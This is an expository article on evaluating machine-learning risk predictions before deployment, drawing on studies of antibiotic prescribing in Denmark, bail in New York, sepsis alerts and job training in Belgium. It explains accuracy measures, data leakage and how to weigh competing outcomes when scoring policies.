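# How to evaluate a machine-learning risk prediction before it is used in decisions that people already make

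## Why an accurate prediction may not improve decisions

Many decisions in medicine, law and public administration depend on a forecast. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic has to estimate how likely it is that bacteria are causing the illness, and a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to estimate how likely the defendant is to come back to court. Machine-learning models, which find patterns in records of past cases, can produce such forecasts as a probability for each new case. It is fairly easy to check how accurate these forecasts are, but harder to tell whether doctors or judges would make better decisions with them, because that also depends on what they already know and what they are trying to achieve. In an ex ante evaluation, analysts try to find this out before anyone uses the model. They take past cases, work out which decisions a proposed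 policy would have produced, and compare the results with those of the status quo, the decisions people actually made.

Economists call a choice of this sort a prediction policy problem: the best action depends on an outcome that the decision maker does not yet know, and a forecast supplies the missing piece. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explained the idea with rain. Someone who sees clouds in the morning and wonders whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. A policymaker who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If Y is the outcome, X₀ the action and π the payoff (the value of the result), the effect of the action on the payoff has two parts:

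dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action. An umbrella is more valuable the harder it rains, so estimating this term requires a forecast of the outcome, Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so this term is zero and the decision requires only a forecast. The same is true of antibiotics, because a prescription cannot change whether bacteria were present when the patient arrived.

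"Prediction Policy Problems" examines hip and knee replacement among patients of Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies within the year. The paper simulates giving the operations of the 10% of recipients with the highest predicted mortality to eligible patients at ordinary risk. This would have averted 10,512 futile operations and freed $158 million a year, but it would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Somebody has to judge whether avoiding one futile operation justifies making nearly four other patients wait.

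The psychologist Paul Meehl compared human judgement with statistical formulas in 1954, and many studies followed. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled those on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. The formulas did substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) makes the more basic objection that this research defines "better" as better on average, under a fixed score, with every prediction drawn from machine-readable data. Under that definition, the best possible predictor is always a statistical rule.

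The older studies also relied on limited evidence. Some looked only at people whom an employer had hired, or scored a rule on one narrow aspect of a job. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) raised both problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City, where judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant will await trial at home or in jail. State law required the judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, and the records show that outcome only for defendants who were released.

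### Measuring accuracy

In *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill*, Ribers and Ullrich (2023) asked whether a model trained on laboratory results and administrative records could improve antibiotic prescribing at 175 Danish clinics. They studied first consultations for suspected urinary tract infection, where doctors decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic about three days before a laboratory result arrives.

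On average, 38 percent of a clinic's tested patients had a bacterial infection. Doctors prescribed at once to 60 percent of the infected patients and to 26 percent of the others. The table applies these averages to 100 patients. Its lower rows sort the same patients by predicted risk, which is a model's estimate of the probability of infection based on data available at the visit. The model is hypothetical, to keep the arithmetic simple.

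| | Infected | Not infected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribed | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| Doctor waited | 15 | 46 | 61 |
| Predicted risk 80% | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Predicted risk 40% | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Predicted risk 20% | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Everyone | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of infected patients who received a prescription, which was 23 out of 38, or about 61 percent. The false positive rate is the share of uninfected patients who received one, which was 16 out of 62, or about 26 percent. A doctor can raise the true positive rate by prescribing more freely, but this tends to raise the false positive rate too, so each rate is hard to interpret without the other.

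Each cut-off for prescribing gives a true positive rate and a false positive rate. Prescribing only to the group at 80 percent risk gives a true positive rate of 42 percent and a false positive rate of 6 percent. Adding the group at 40 percent risk raises these to 74 and 35 percent. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, and joins them to the corners where nobody or everybody gets a prescription. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen infected patient has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen uninfected one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented model has an AUC of 0.74, close to the 0.725 of the real Danish model and the 0.707 of the New York one.

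AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match actual rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 40 percent, 40 percent should turn out to be infected, as 12 of 30 do in the table. If a programming error halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay at 0.74, but a doctor who prescribes only when the predicted risk is above 50 percent would treat nobody. Real models are usually miscalibrated by less than this. Among the 1 percent of released New York defendants with the highest predicted risk, the predicted chance of a missed court date was 62.6 percent and the actual rate was 56.3 percent.

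*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends checking ranking and calibration separately, and treats clinical utility as a separate question. To assess utility, it favours net benefit, which compares the decisions a model would produce with those of a competing model or a default such as treating everybody or nobody. This brings the evaluation closer to real decisions, but few clinics treat everybody or nobody. They already choose which patients to treat, with some success, so a new tool has to improve on those choices.

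### The same AUC with different gains

Suppose the invented model made all the prescribing decisions in the table and was limited to 16 unnecessary prescriptions, the same number the doctors made. It would prescribe to everyone at 80 percent risk and to 20 of the 30 patients at 40 percent risk. Despite its AUC of 0.74, it would treat an average of 24 infected patients out of the hundred in the table, compared with the 23 the doctors treated.

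The same model could help other doctors far more, or not at all. A doctor who prescribed to 50 patients by tossing a coin would treat 19 infected people on average, while prescribing to the 50 patients with the highest predicted risk would reach 28. But a doctor who can already tell from age and medical history which patients belong in the two upper risk groups would treat those 28 without the model and gain nothing from it. In the bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues described two extremes. If judges sorted defendants perfectly into a riskier and a safer half, even a model with a very high AUC could not improve their release decisions, whereas a weak model could help judges who released people at random.

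Some of a model's accuracy may come from the people it is meant to help. Medical records contain entries that reflect what clinicians suspected, such as test orders. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) separates two quantities that an evaluator could easily confuse: how much these entries improve prediction when added to the rest of the record, and how much the model's output adds for a clinician who has already formed a judgement. The first can be positive when the second is zero, because the model's output repeats what the clinician already suspected.

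The decision maker may also have private information that is missing from the model's data. A doctor hears the patient describe the pain and can test urine on the spot. Suppose this lets the doctor identify 10 of the 12 infected patients in the middle group of the table, while wrongly including 3 of the 18 others. Counting the top group, the doctor now treats 26 infected and 7 uninfected patients, for a total of 33 prescriptions. A rule that allotted 33 prescriptions by predicted risk alone would reach about 21 infected patients. Replacing the doctor's decisions with this rule would do harm, even though the model's AUC is unchanged. In practice, Danish doctors have some information of this kind. When Ribers and Ullrich added each doctor's own prescribing decision to the model's inputs, the AUC rose from 0.725 to 0.79.

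Having more information does not guarantee better decisions, though. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) contrasts a judge who uses additional information to correct an algorithm's errors with one who draws the wrong inference from it. The two may overrule the algorithm equally often. Always following the algorithm would make the first judge's decisions worse and the second's better, and we cannot tell from the AUC which kind of judge we have.

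Decisions also depend on goals. Suppose two doctors both rank patients exactly as the model does. One worries about sick patients going untreated and prescribes above a risk of 30 percent, while the other worries about antibiotic resistance and prescribes only above 50 percent. Neither is mistaken about risk, but they differ in preference weight, which is how heavily they count one more prescription against one infection left untreated until the laboratory result arrives. In criminal sentencing, a model might forecast reoffending better than any judge, but sentences also serve deterrence and retribution and respond to remorse. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore thought it would be foolish to conclude from the forecast alone that the sentences could be improved. They chose to study bail because the law gives the judge a much narrower task.

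### Information, objectives and who decides

A policy built around a prediction can change the information people have, the objective they serve, or who makes the decision. Showing doctors each patient's predicted risk changes only their information. A tax on antibiotics, or a campaign about resistance, changes their objective by changing how they weigh the drawbacks of prescribing, but gives them no information about the individual patient. A threshold rule, under which every patient above a fixed predicted risk gets a prescription, takes the decision away from the doctor. It usually also changes the objective, because the threshold reflects someone's view of how to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of prescribing, and the information, because the rule may ignore what the doctor learned at the visit.

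In the table, moving the doctor who prescribes above 30 percent to a 50 percent cut-off reduces prescriptions from 50 to 20 and unnecessary ones from 22 to 4, but it also reduces treated infections from 28 to 16. All of these changes come from the new cut-off. The prediction contributed nothing, because this doctor already ranked patients just as the model does, so it would be a mistake to credit the model with the drop in unnecessary prescriptions.

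Ribers and Ullrich found a milder version of this problem in Danish data. When they simulated a threshold rule that kept the number of treated infections constant, prescribing fell by 8.9 percent. They then simulated giving doctors the predictions while leaving their preferences unchanged. Even assuming that doctors used the predictions perfectly, prescribing rose by 3.5 percent, because better-informed doctors found more infections worth treating immediately. Part of the fall under the rule therefore came from imposing weights that differed from the doctors' own. A health ministry that looked only at the 8.9 percent might give doctors the predictions and full discretion, and expect a reduction that the predictions alone would not produce.

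The New York study limits this problem by holding one side of the trade-off fixed. Its simulated rule, at the release rate the judges already had, would have reduced missed court dates by about a quarter, and valuing that gain requires no new judgment about how many missed dates a night in jail is worth. But the simulation replaces the judges' decisions with the rule's, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not proposing to let algorithms decide bail. In practice, judges would receive the predictions as advice and might not follow it. The figure is best read as an estimate of the room for improvement, and a court that buys an advisory tool should expect a smaller gain.

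### Evaluating before use

Tools that organisations adopt for their accuracy have often disappointed. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that many algorithms in American criminal justice were no more accurate than the people using them, or had no effect on outcomes, and that few had been properly evaluated before deployment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin that appears to have had little or no effect on students.

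The strongest evidence on whether a tool helps is a randomised trial, in which chance determines which cases or decision makers get it. Trials are expensive and can be very slow. One that Liu and colleagues describe, of a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University, took six years to show a rise of 7 percentage points in the graduation rate. Some trials would also be unethical. Randomly choosing which judges see a risk score may be acceptable, but jailing defendants at random to learn who would have come back is not. A simulation on past cases exposes no patient or defendant to a bad rule. It can also compare dozens of policies with little more work than testing one, which is a good reason to run it first and then use a trial to test the policies that do well.

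Data on past cases cannot, on their own, show how people will behave once they have the tool. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues recount, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so even perfect predictions would have achieved little there. Liu and colleagues also note that a weak predictor could improve outcomes if its introduction brings closer oversight or more consistent decisions. Even when a decision seems to need only a prediction, evaluating the tool therefore involves a causal question. A model can forecast an infection without causal knowledge, but predicting how the forecast will affect a doctor's behaviour requires it. For that reason, they recommend combining the analysis of past data with an experiment after deployment.

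## Defining the decision, its timing and the data

An ex ante evaluation is fair only if the actual and simulated decisions concern the same choice, made at the same moment, using only information that existed at the time. Analysts should write down the details of the decision before they train a model. The table lists these details for the Danish prescribing study.

| Item | Danish prescribing |
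|---|---|
| Unit of decision | One first visit to a general practice for a suspected urinary tract infection |
| Options | Prescribe an antibiotic at once, or wait for the laboratory result |
| Moment of choice | The visit, before the laboratory has replied |
| What the doctor could know | Symptoms, the patient's account and history, quick urine tests done at the clinic |
| What the model may use | Records that existed before the visit |
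| Outcome | Whether the laboratory finds bacteria in the urine sample |
| Population | Men and non-pregnant women whose doctor sent a sample, with no antibiotic or laboratory test in the previous four weeks |

The unit of decision is harder to settle when a tool keeps updating its forecast. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a hospital record system, warns clinicians that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested its second version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each stay by the highest prediction before any sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. The lower figure better reflects the decision clinicians face, because they have to respond to predictions as they come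 and cannot know whether the current one will be the highest of the stay.

The options need to be defined with the same care. A Danish doctor who waits for the result is only delaying treatment, because the patient can still get an antibiotic when it arrives. Ribers and Ullrich left out the choice of drug, which would have been a separate prediction problem. Two antibiotics made up 82 percent of prescriptions for these infections.

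### The Danish patients and their doctors

Every resident of Denmark has an assigned general practitioner, who earns nothing from prescribing. Personal identification numbers link medical, prescription and social records across the country. Ribers and Ullrich combined these records with test results from the laboratories of two large hospitals, which serve about 1.7 million people in the capital region. They then kept only the samples for which a doctor faced the decision in the table above.

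| Step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Urine samples from general practices, 2010 to 2012 | | 156,694 |
| Drop samples from pregnant women | 39,592 | 117,102 |
| Drop patients with an antibiotic or a laboratory test in the previous 28 days | 51,183 | 65,919 |
| Set aside 2010 for training the model | 17,513 | 48,406 |
| Drop clinics with fewer than 100 consultations | 11,434 | 36,972 |

Most samples from pregnant women were routine checks with no suspected infection. Patients with a recent test or prescription might have been in the middle of a long treatment, and their doctors might already have had a laboratory result. Removing both groups left 65,919 first consultations at 583 clinics. The last step kept only the 175 clinics with enough cases to estimate their doctors' skill and preferences separately for each clinic. An evaluation that needs only overall totals can keep the smaller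 clinics. Ribers and Ullrich, in *Machine learning and physician prescribing*, used all 48,406 consultations from 2011 and 2012.

Everyone in these samples had a laboratory test, so the results apply directly to patients who have one. At an average clinic, the number of patients who had a laboratory test was only about a third of the number who had a dipstick test, the quick urine test that doctors use for most urinary complaints. Applying the results to patients without a laboratory test requires a separate check.

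Doctors at the 175 clinics often treated the wrong patients, although they prescribed at once in 39 percent of consultations and the laboratory found bacteria in a similar share, 38 percent. As noted earlier, they immediately treated 60 percent of infected patients and 26 percent of uninfected ones. Both treatment rates are averages that count every clinic equally, with standard deviations across clinics of 14 and 10 percentage points respectively. In the larger sample of 48,406 consultations, doctors wrote 18,872 immediate prescriptions, of which 7,470 went to patients without a bacterial infection. Another 7,413 patients had an infection but did not get an immediate prescription.

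#### The moment of choice

The laboratory result arrives an average of 3.1 days after the visit. Analysts can then use it to assess the doctor's decision, whatever it was.

The Danish register records when a patient bought an antibiotic, but not when the doctor prescribed it. Ribers and Ullrich counted a purchase on the day of the test or the day after as a first prescription. Extending the window to the day the laboratory reported the result did not change their conclusions, but a longer window would have included prescriptions that doctors wrote after seeing it. Among infected patients who got no antibiotic at first, 64 percent received one later. Counting those prescriptions would raise the share of infected patients recorded as treated at once from 61 to about 86 percent, and there would seem to be little room for a prediction tool to improve doctors' decisions.

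A prediction can also arrive after the decision has been made. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The first version of the model alerted clinicians with a median lead time of 0 minutes, so a typical alert left them almost no time to act.

To test for this problem, analysts can score only the predictions made before clinicians began to act. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* counted an order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) as the start of action. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 across four sites to 0.80–0.90, and the median lead time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. The result can depend on which order is used, though. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis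 Definitions*, under one standard definition of sepsis, the AUC did not fall when predictions were limited to those made before orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they were limited to those made before the first lactate order.

#### The outcome

Many medical outcomes depend on treatment, so a model trained on them learns the effects of past treatment along with the patient's risk. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) discusses another group's model for predicting deaths from pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because the hospital's policy was to send them straight to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide who could safely go home, patients with asthma might have lost the care that was protecting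 them. The outcome that matters for this decision is death without intensive care, which the records cannot include for patients who went there.

Even the Danish outcome doesn't exactly match the need for treatment. After seeing the positive results of the patients who had waited, doctors gave antibiotics to only 64 percent of them. Some had probably recovered, since an estimated 24 percent of these infections clear up without treatment. Counting every patient with a positive test as needing an antibiotic at the first visit therefore probably overstates the benefit of treating at once.

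### Keeping later information out of the model

Leakage occurs when a model learns from information that would not yet exist at the time of the decision. The model then looks more accurate in the evaluation than it will be in use.

This could happen in many places in the Danish model, which uses 1,557 variables, including age, gender, income, past prescriptions, earlier laboratory results, hospital stays and similar records for members of the patient's household. The algorithm, XGBoost, builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Every variable needs a date, and some dates are imprecise. Danish insurance claims show only the week of a consultation, so a claim from the week of the test could belong to a return visit after the result came back. Unless analysts can establish the order of events, it is safer to leave such claims out. They must also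 leave out the doctor's own prescription, except when testing what the doctor knows.

The way analysts test a model can also cause leakage. They often set aside a random part of the data, train the model on the rest and measure its accuracy on the part set aside. Suppose a woman visits her doctor in March and again in October, and the random split puts the October visit in the training data and the March visit in the test data. Her October record includes the March laboratory result in her medical history, so the training data contain the answer the model is supposed to predict for March. The 211 consultations at an average clinic came from 169 patients, so repeat visits are common enough for this to matter. Household records create the same problem, because a husband's later visit may bring his wife's earlier result into the training data.

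Keeping each household on one side of the split would solve this, but conditions also change over time. In March 2012, 36 percent of tested patients were infected, compared with 43 percent in July. A model trained on a random selection of visits from both months could learn that difference, but a model used on the first of July could not have been trained on any of that month's results.

Ribers and Ullrich therefore split the data by date. They used 2010 to choose the algorithm's settings and divided 2011 and 2012 into 24 monthly test periods. For each month, they retrained the model on all earlier consultations and predicted the results for that month alone. The training data grew from 17,513 consultations for the first test month to 63,965 for the last.

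The AUC was 0.721 across all 24 months and ranged from 0.69 to 0.74 in individual months. (The 0.725 given earlier is for the 175 larger clinics.) A model trained only once, on the 2010 data, reached 0.709. The small difference suggests that the link between patients' records and their infections changed little over the two years, so a health service might not need to retrain every month. Calibration was still worse in some months. In March 2012, the average predicted risk was 39 percent, three percentage points above the actual rate, even with monthly retraining. A policy with a fixed cut-off would have treated some patients that month because the model overestimated their risk.

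A policy's cut-offs can also depend on later information. In *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019), an earlier version of the study, Ribers and Ullrich used separate parts of the data to train the model, choose the policy's cut-offs and measure the results. The simulated policy reduced prescribing by 7.42 percent with cut-offs chosen in advance, but appeared to reduce it by 9.57 percent when they were chosen with hindsight. A health ministry has to set its cut-offs in advance, so it should plan on the smaller figure.

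### When risk is the wrong target

A forecast of risk tells us who is likely to do badly if nobody acts. It does not always tell us who would gain most from action. Let Y be some harm, such as staying unemployed, with Y(0) the harm if nobody acts and Y(1) the harm if somebody does. For a person with recorded data X, Liu and colleagues contrast two kinds of rule, which for a harmful outcome become:

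- Risk rule: act if E[Y(0) | X] > t
- Effect rule: act if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

Here E is the expected value and t is a cut-off that can differ between the rules. The difference between Y(0) and Y(1) is the treatment effect.

For antibiotics, the two rules can rank patients in the same order. If early treatment spares every infected patient the same amount of illness and does nothing for anyone else, the expected benefit is the risk of infection multiplied by a constant. This would not be true if some infected patients gained much more than others, for example because delay is more dangerous for them.

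In job training, by contrast, the people at highest risk may not benefit most. Suppose one jobseeker has an 80 percent chance of staying unemployed without a course and a 75 percent chance with it, while another's chance would fall from 50 to 30 percent. If the course has only one place, a rule that ranks people by risk gives it to the first jobseeker, even though it would reduce the second's chance of staying unemployed by four times as many percentage points.

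Several American states profile people who claim unemployment benefits and send those with the longest predicted spells to compulsory employment services. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which a better model improved these predictions, but predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much people gained from the services. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found a worse mismatch between prediction and benefit in an experiment with more than 53,000 students in New York. Reminders to renew financial aid applications, sent to randomly chosen students, raised the share who applied on time from 37 to 43 percent in the first year and from 38 to 50 percent in the second. Sending the reminders first to the students least likely to apply would have done very poorly. The best policy started with students who had an intermediate chance of applying, many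 of whom perhaps needed only a small push.

#### Training for unemployed people in Belgium

*Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2020) studied about 60,000 people in Flanders, Belgium, who lost their jobs between December 2014 and June 2016. Caseworkers assigned some of them to short vocational training, longer vocational training or orientation training, which helps people choose an occupation. Over the next 30 months, short vocational training added an average of 3.4 months of employment compared with no programme, and longer vocational training added 1.0. Orientation training reduced employment by 1.4 months, largely because participants were slower to find work at first.

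The effects varied widely between people. Short vocational training added 5.8 months of work for people born outside Belgium and 2.1 for those born there. People with poor job prospects generally gained more, so a risk score would have been of some use, but caseworkers could not have used it to choose between programmes. When Cockx and colleagues sorted jobseekers into eight groups by their estimated gains, four had the same expected employment without training, about 13 months. Orientation training reduced employment by 2.8 months in one of those four groups and increased it by 2.5 months in another.

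The caseworkers do not seem to have used these differences. Under their assignments, people worked for an average of 16.1 months, and a simulated random assignment with nearly the same number of places gave the same average. This may be partly because the employment service judged caseworkers by placement rates, for example whether 70 percent of participants had a job within six months of finishing. Caseworkers can meet such a target by training people who would have found work anyway.

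Cockx and colleagues then simulated giving the existing places to people with larger estimated gains. Average employment rose only to 16.4 months, because 6 percent of people had a place. Among those whose assignment changed, time in work rose by 14 to 19 percent, depending on the procedure. A much simpler rule, based on at most three questions about age, country of birth, knowledge of Dutch or recent work, produced a 15 percent increase.

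These gains are less certain than the Danish ones, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared in a different programme. Cockx and colleagues estimated the effects by comparing people with similar records who had been in different programmes. This comparison works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the assignment and the person's job prospects. If caseworkers sent the most motivated people on short courses, and the records did not capture motivation, those courses would look more effective than they were. A placebo test, which looks for effects where there should be none, showed no sign of such bias but cannot rule it out. The individual estimates were also imprecise, and only about 34 percent of those for short vocational training differed significantly from zero. Assigning people to the programmes with the largest estimated effects will partly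 select overestimates, so the simulated gains may be too high.

The Danish study avoids the first of these problems because the laboratory result is available for treated and untreated patients alike, although a doctor may know much that is missing from the records. An agency that wants to allocate training according to how much it helps will usually need a randomised trial or a very convincing comparison group. It may still decide to help the people at highest risk first because they have the strongest claim, but as Liu and colleagues argue, it should then defend that choice on moral grounds and not assume that it is efficient.

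### Signs of a faulty specification

Mistakes in the specification often leave traces in the results:

- Leakage from the future: the AUC drops sharply when analysts replace a random split with a split by date.
- Too long a window for counting decisions: decision makers seem to get much better at identifying true cases around the day the outcome becomes known.
- Forecasts that come too late: the median lead time is close to zero, or the AUC falls when analysts discard predictions made after staff had begun to act.
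- The wrong unit: the AUC is high for whole cases but much lower for the separate predictions that people have to act on.
- An outcome altered by past treatment: patients whom doctors consider especially vulnerable have surprisingly low predicted risk.
- Cases with no real decision, such as routine checks: nearly everyone in some subgroup received the same decision, and the estimated gain changes when analysts remove that subgroup.
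- Risk used in place of a treatment effect: in a trial, people with high predicted risk gain no more from the action than people with low predicted risk.

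## Choosing how to score outcomes when values differ

A new policy rarely improves every outcome at once. If doctors prescribe more freely, they treat more infections early, but they also use more antibiotics, which helps bacteria become resistant. To tell whether such a change is an improvement, analysts need a payoff that puts both effects on one scale. For each patient, Ribers and Ullrich used:

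π = −y(1 − d) − βd

Here y is 1 if the laboratory finds bacteria and 0 if it does not, and d is 1 if the doctor prescribes at the first visit and 0 if the doctor waits. The symbol β (beta) is the preference weight introduced earlier: the cost of one more prescription when leaving one infection untreated until the laboratory result arrives costs 1. Ribers and Ullrich avoided putting either cost in money because nobody has reliable estimates of what resistance costs. The formula gives four possible payoffs:

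| | Infected (y = 1) | Not infected (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe (d = 1) | −β | −β |
| Wait (d = 0) | −1 | 0 |

The doctor does not know y during the visit, so let p be the probability of infection given what the doctor does know. Prescribing has a payoff of −β whatever the laboratory finds. Waiting has a payoff of −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is −p. Prescribing is therefore better when p is greater than β. A doctor with a weight of β = 0.4 should prescribe whenever the risk of infection is above 40 percent. A doctor with a weight of 0 should always prescribe, and one with a weight of 1 or more should always wait.

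β is easy to misread because the formula subtracts it for every prescription, including the necessary ones. Treating an infected patient early gains 1 − β, and treating an uninfected patient loses β. Someone who thinks an unnecessary prescription is half as bad as a missed infection therefore has a β of one third, since β/(1 − β) is then one half. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the other scale, which assigns a loss of 0 to correct decisions, 1 to a missed case and an adjustable amount to a false alarm. The two scales rank policies identically after conversion, but an analyst who used one half as β in this example would set the cut-off at 50 percent instead of 33 percent.

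The formula also leaves out the antibiotics that patients receive later. If a share ρ of infections clears up during the wait and the rest lead to a prescription afterwards, the loss from leaving an infection untreated is 1 + β(1 − ρ), and the cut-off falls to β/(1 + β(1 − ρ)). With a weight of 0.5 and the 24 percent recovery rate mentioned earlier, the cut-off is 36 percent. Waiting saves fewer antibiotics than it seems to, so a lower risk justifies prescribing at once. Ribers and Ullrich's simulated decisions are the same under either formula, and only the meaning of β changes. A health ministry that announces a weight should therefore say whether it has allowed for later prescriptions.

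### Scoring a whole policy

Suppose a policy replaces a doctor's actual decision, d, with a new one, δ. The patient's payoff changes by y(δ − d) − β(δ − d). Adding this up over all patients gives the score of the policy:

Score = change in treated infections − β × change in prescriptions

Both changes refer to the first visit and are relative to the status quo. Dividing the score by 1 − β and by the number of patients gives the difference in net benefit, the measure of clinical utility described earlier.

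The next table scores three rules for the 100 invented patients in the first section. Their doctors wrote 39 prescriptions and treated 23 infections.

| Who gets a prescription | Change in treated infections | Change in prescriptions | Score if β = 0.2 | Score if β = 0.4 | Score if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at 80% risk | −7 | −19 | −3.2 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Patients at 80% risk and, on average, 17.5 of the 30 at 40% risk | 0 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
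| All patients at 80% or 40% risk | +5 | +11 | 2.8 | 0.6 | −1.6 |

The rules differ only in how many patients at 40 percent risk they treat. When β is 0.4, treating one of these patients is worth the same as waiting, so all three rules have the same score. At lower weights it is best to treat the whole group, and at higher weights to treat none.

### Comparisons that hold for any weight

An evaluator who does not know β can look for a policy that beats the status quo whatever β is. The rule in the middle row of the table treats the same number of infections with 1.5 fewer prescriptions, so its score is 1.5β, which is positive for any positive β.

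Ribers and Ullrich used this approach to choose the cut-offs for a rule that uses the prediction to decide low-risk and high-risk cases and leaves the rest to doctors. They picked the pair of cut-offs that minimized prescriptions without changing the number of treated infections, which reduced prescribing by 8.1 percent. Other cut-offs would have treated 7.0 percent more infections with the same number of prescriptions. Anyone who wants both fewer untreated infections and less antibiotic use should prefer either result to the status quo. The bail study's comparison at a fixed release rate uses the same approach, and Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that fewer people could be jailed without increasing missed court dates.

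This method can show that the status quo leaves room for improvement, but it does not identify the best policy. In the table, the middle rule always beats the doctors, but at any weight other than 0.4 one of the other rules beats it. Similarly, in the Danish data, a delegation rule could cut prescribing by 20 percent but would delay treatment for 10.8 percent of the infected patients whom doctors treated at once. Over two years, that is about 3,770 fewer prescriptions and 1,230 delayed treatments, which improves on the status quo if β is above 0.33. Compared with the milder rule, it saves only about 2,250 more prescriptions for the same 1,230 delayed treatments, so it is better than that rule only if β is above 0.55. A ministry with a weight of 0.45 would therefore do better with the milder rule, even though the stricter one also improves on what doctors do now.

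Sampling error also weakens the claim that a result holds for every weight. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in treated infections under the milder rule is −1.2 to 1.0 percent. At the lower end, the rule would miss about 140 infections that doctors now treat at once, and it would improve on the status quo only if β were above roughly 0.09. The finding would then still hold for the weights most people would choose, but not for every positive weight.

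### Scoring over a range of weights

When a policy improves one outcome and worsens another, analysts can calculate its score at every plausible weight. Ribers and Ullrich did this for weights from 0 to 1 and expressed each policy's gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

W(β) = (payoff of the policy − payoff of the status quo) / (payoff of perfect decisions − payoff of the status quo)

W is 0 for decisions that score the same as the status quo and 1 for perfect decisions, which would give an immediate prescription to every infected patient and nobody else. Among the 100 invented patients, perfect decisions would treat 15 more infections with one fewer prescription, for a score of 15 + β. When β is 0.2, the rule that treats both upper risk groups achieves 2.8/15.2, or 18 percent, of the possible gain. When β is 0.6, its W is about −0.10.

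In the Danish simulations, the best policy changed at a weight of about 0.43, which was also the average weight that Ribers and Ullrich estimated for doctors. Below this weight, the best policy was to give doctors the predictions and let them decide. Above it, policies that also pushed prescribing down did better. Making doctors more reluctant to prescribe without giving them better information was not the best policy at any weight. A ministry could therefore rule that policy out without first agreeing on the weight, unless it was much easier to carry out than the others.

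Reporting the weights at which the ranking of policies changes is more useful than averaging the scores over the whole range, because people who disagree about the exact value of β may still all place it on the same side of 0.43. A simple average also treats weights of 0.05 and 0.45 as equally plausible, and few doctors or health officials would agree with that.

### Asking practitioners for their weights

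Evaluators can also ask the people who make the decisions what they value. In *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, Howard, Green and colleagues (2026) asked 49 British clinicians to rank 13 fictional antibiotics by suitability for treating urinary tract infections where they usually worked. The drugs differed in features such as toxicity, whether patients could take them by mouth, and their World Health Organization category. Drugs in the Access category act on a narrower range of bacteria and are potentially less likely to cause resistance. The ranking exercise took about nine minutes on average.

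Howard and colleagues turned the rankings into weights with a ranked logit model. It treats each ranking as a series of choices, first the best of the 13 drugs, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on, and estimates how much each feature changes a drug's chance of being chosen next. Being specific to urinary infections had the largest positive weight and toxicity the largest negative one. The algorithm then calculates the value of each drug for each patient:

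U = p × (O + C + S)

Here p is the predicted probability that the drug works against the patient's bacteria. O reflects the predicted risks of toxicity and of a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause, and C reflects fixed features of the drug, such as its category. S gives extra value to intravenous drugs. It grows exponentially with the severity of the illness and is about 20 times as large for the sickest patients as for the least sick. The basic weight in S came from the clinicians' rankings, but Howard and colleagues chose how steeply it rises with severity.

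The simulation tested the algorithm on 336 emergency patients who came to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. All had bacteria in their urine and had received an antibiotic. For each patient, the simulation compared the prescriber's actual choice with the drug that had the highest value.

| Drug chosen | Algorithm | Prescribers |
|---|---|---|
| Worked against the bacteria in the laboratory | 83.6% | 79.5% |
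| Worked and was in the Access category | 75.6% | 11.9% |
| Worked and was available by mouth | 69.0% | 22.6% |
| Worked and was available intravenously | 31.2% | 65.8% |

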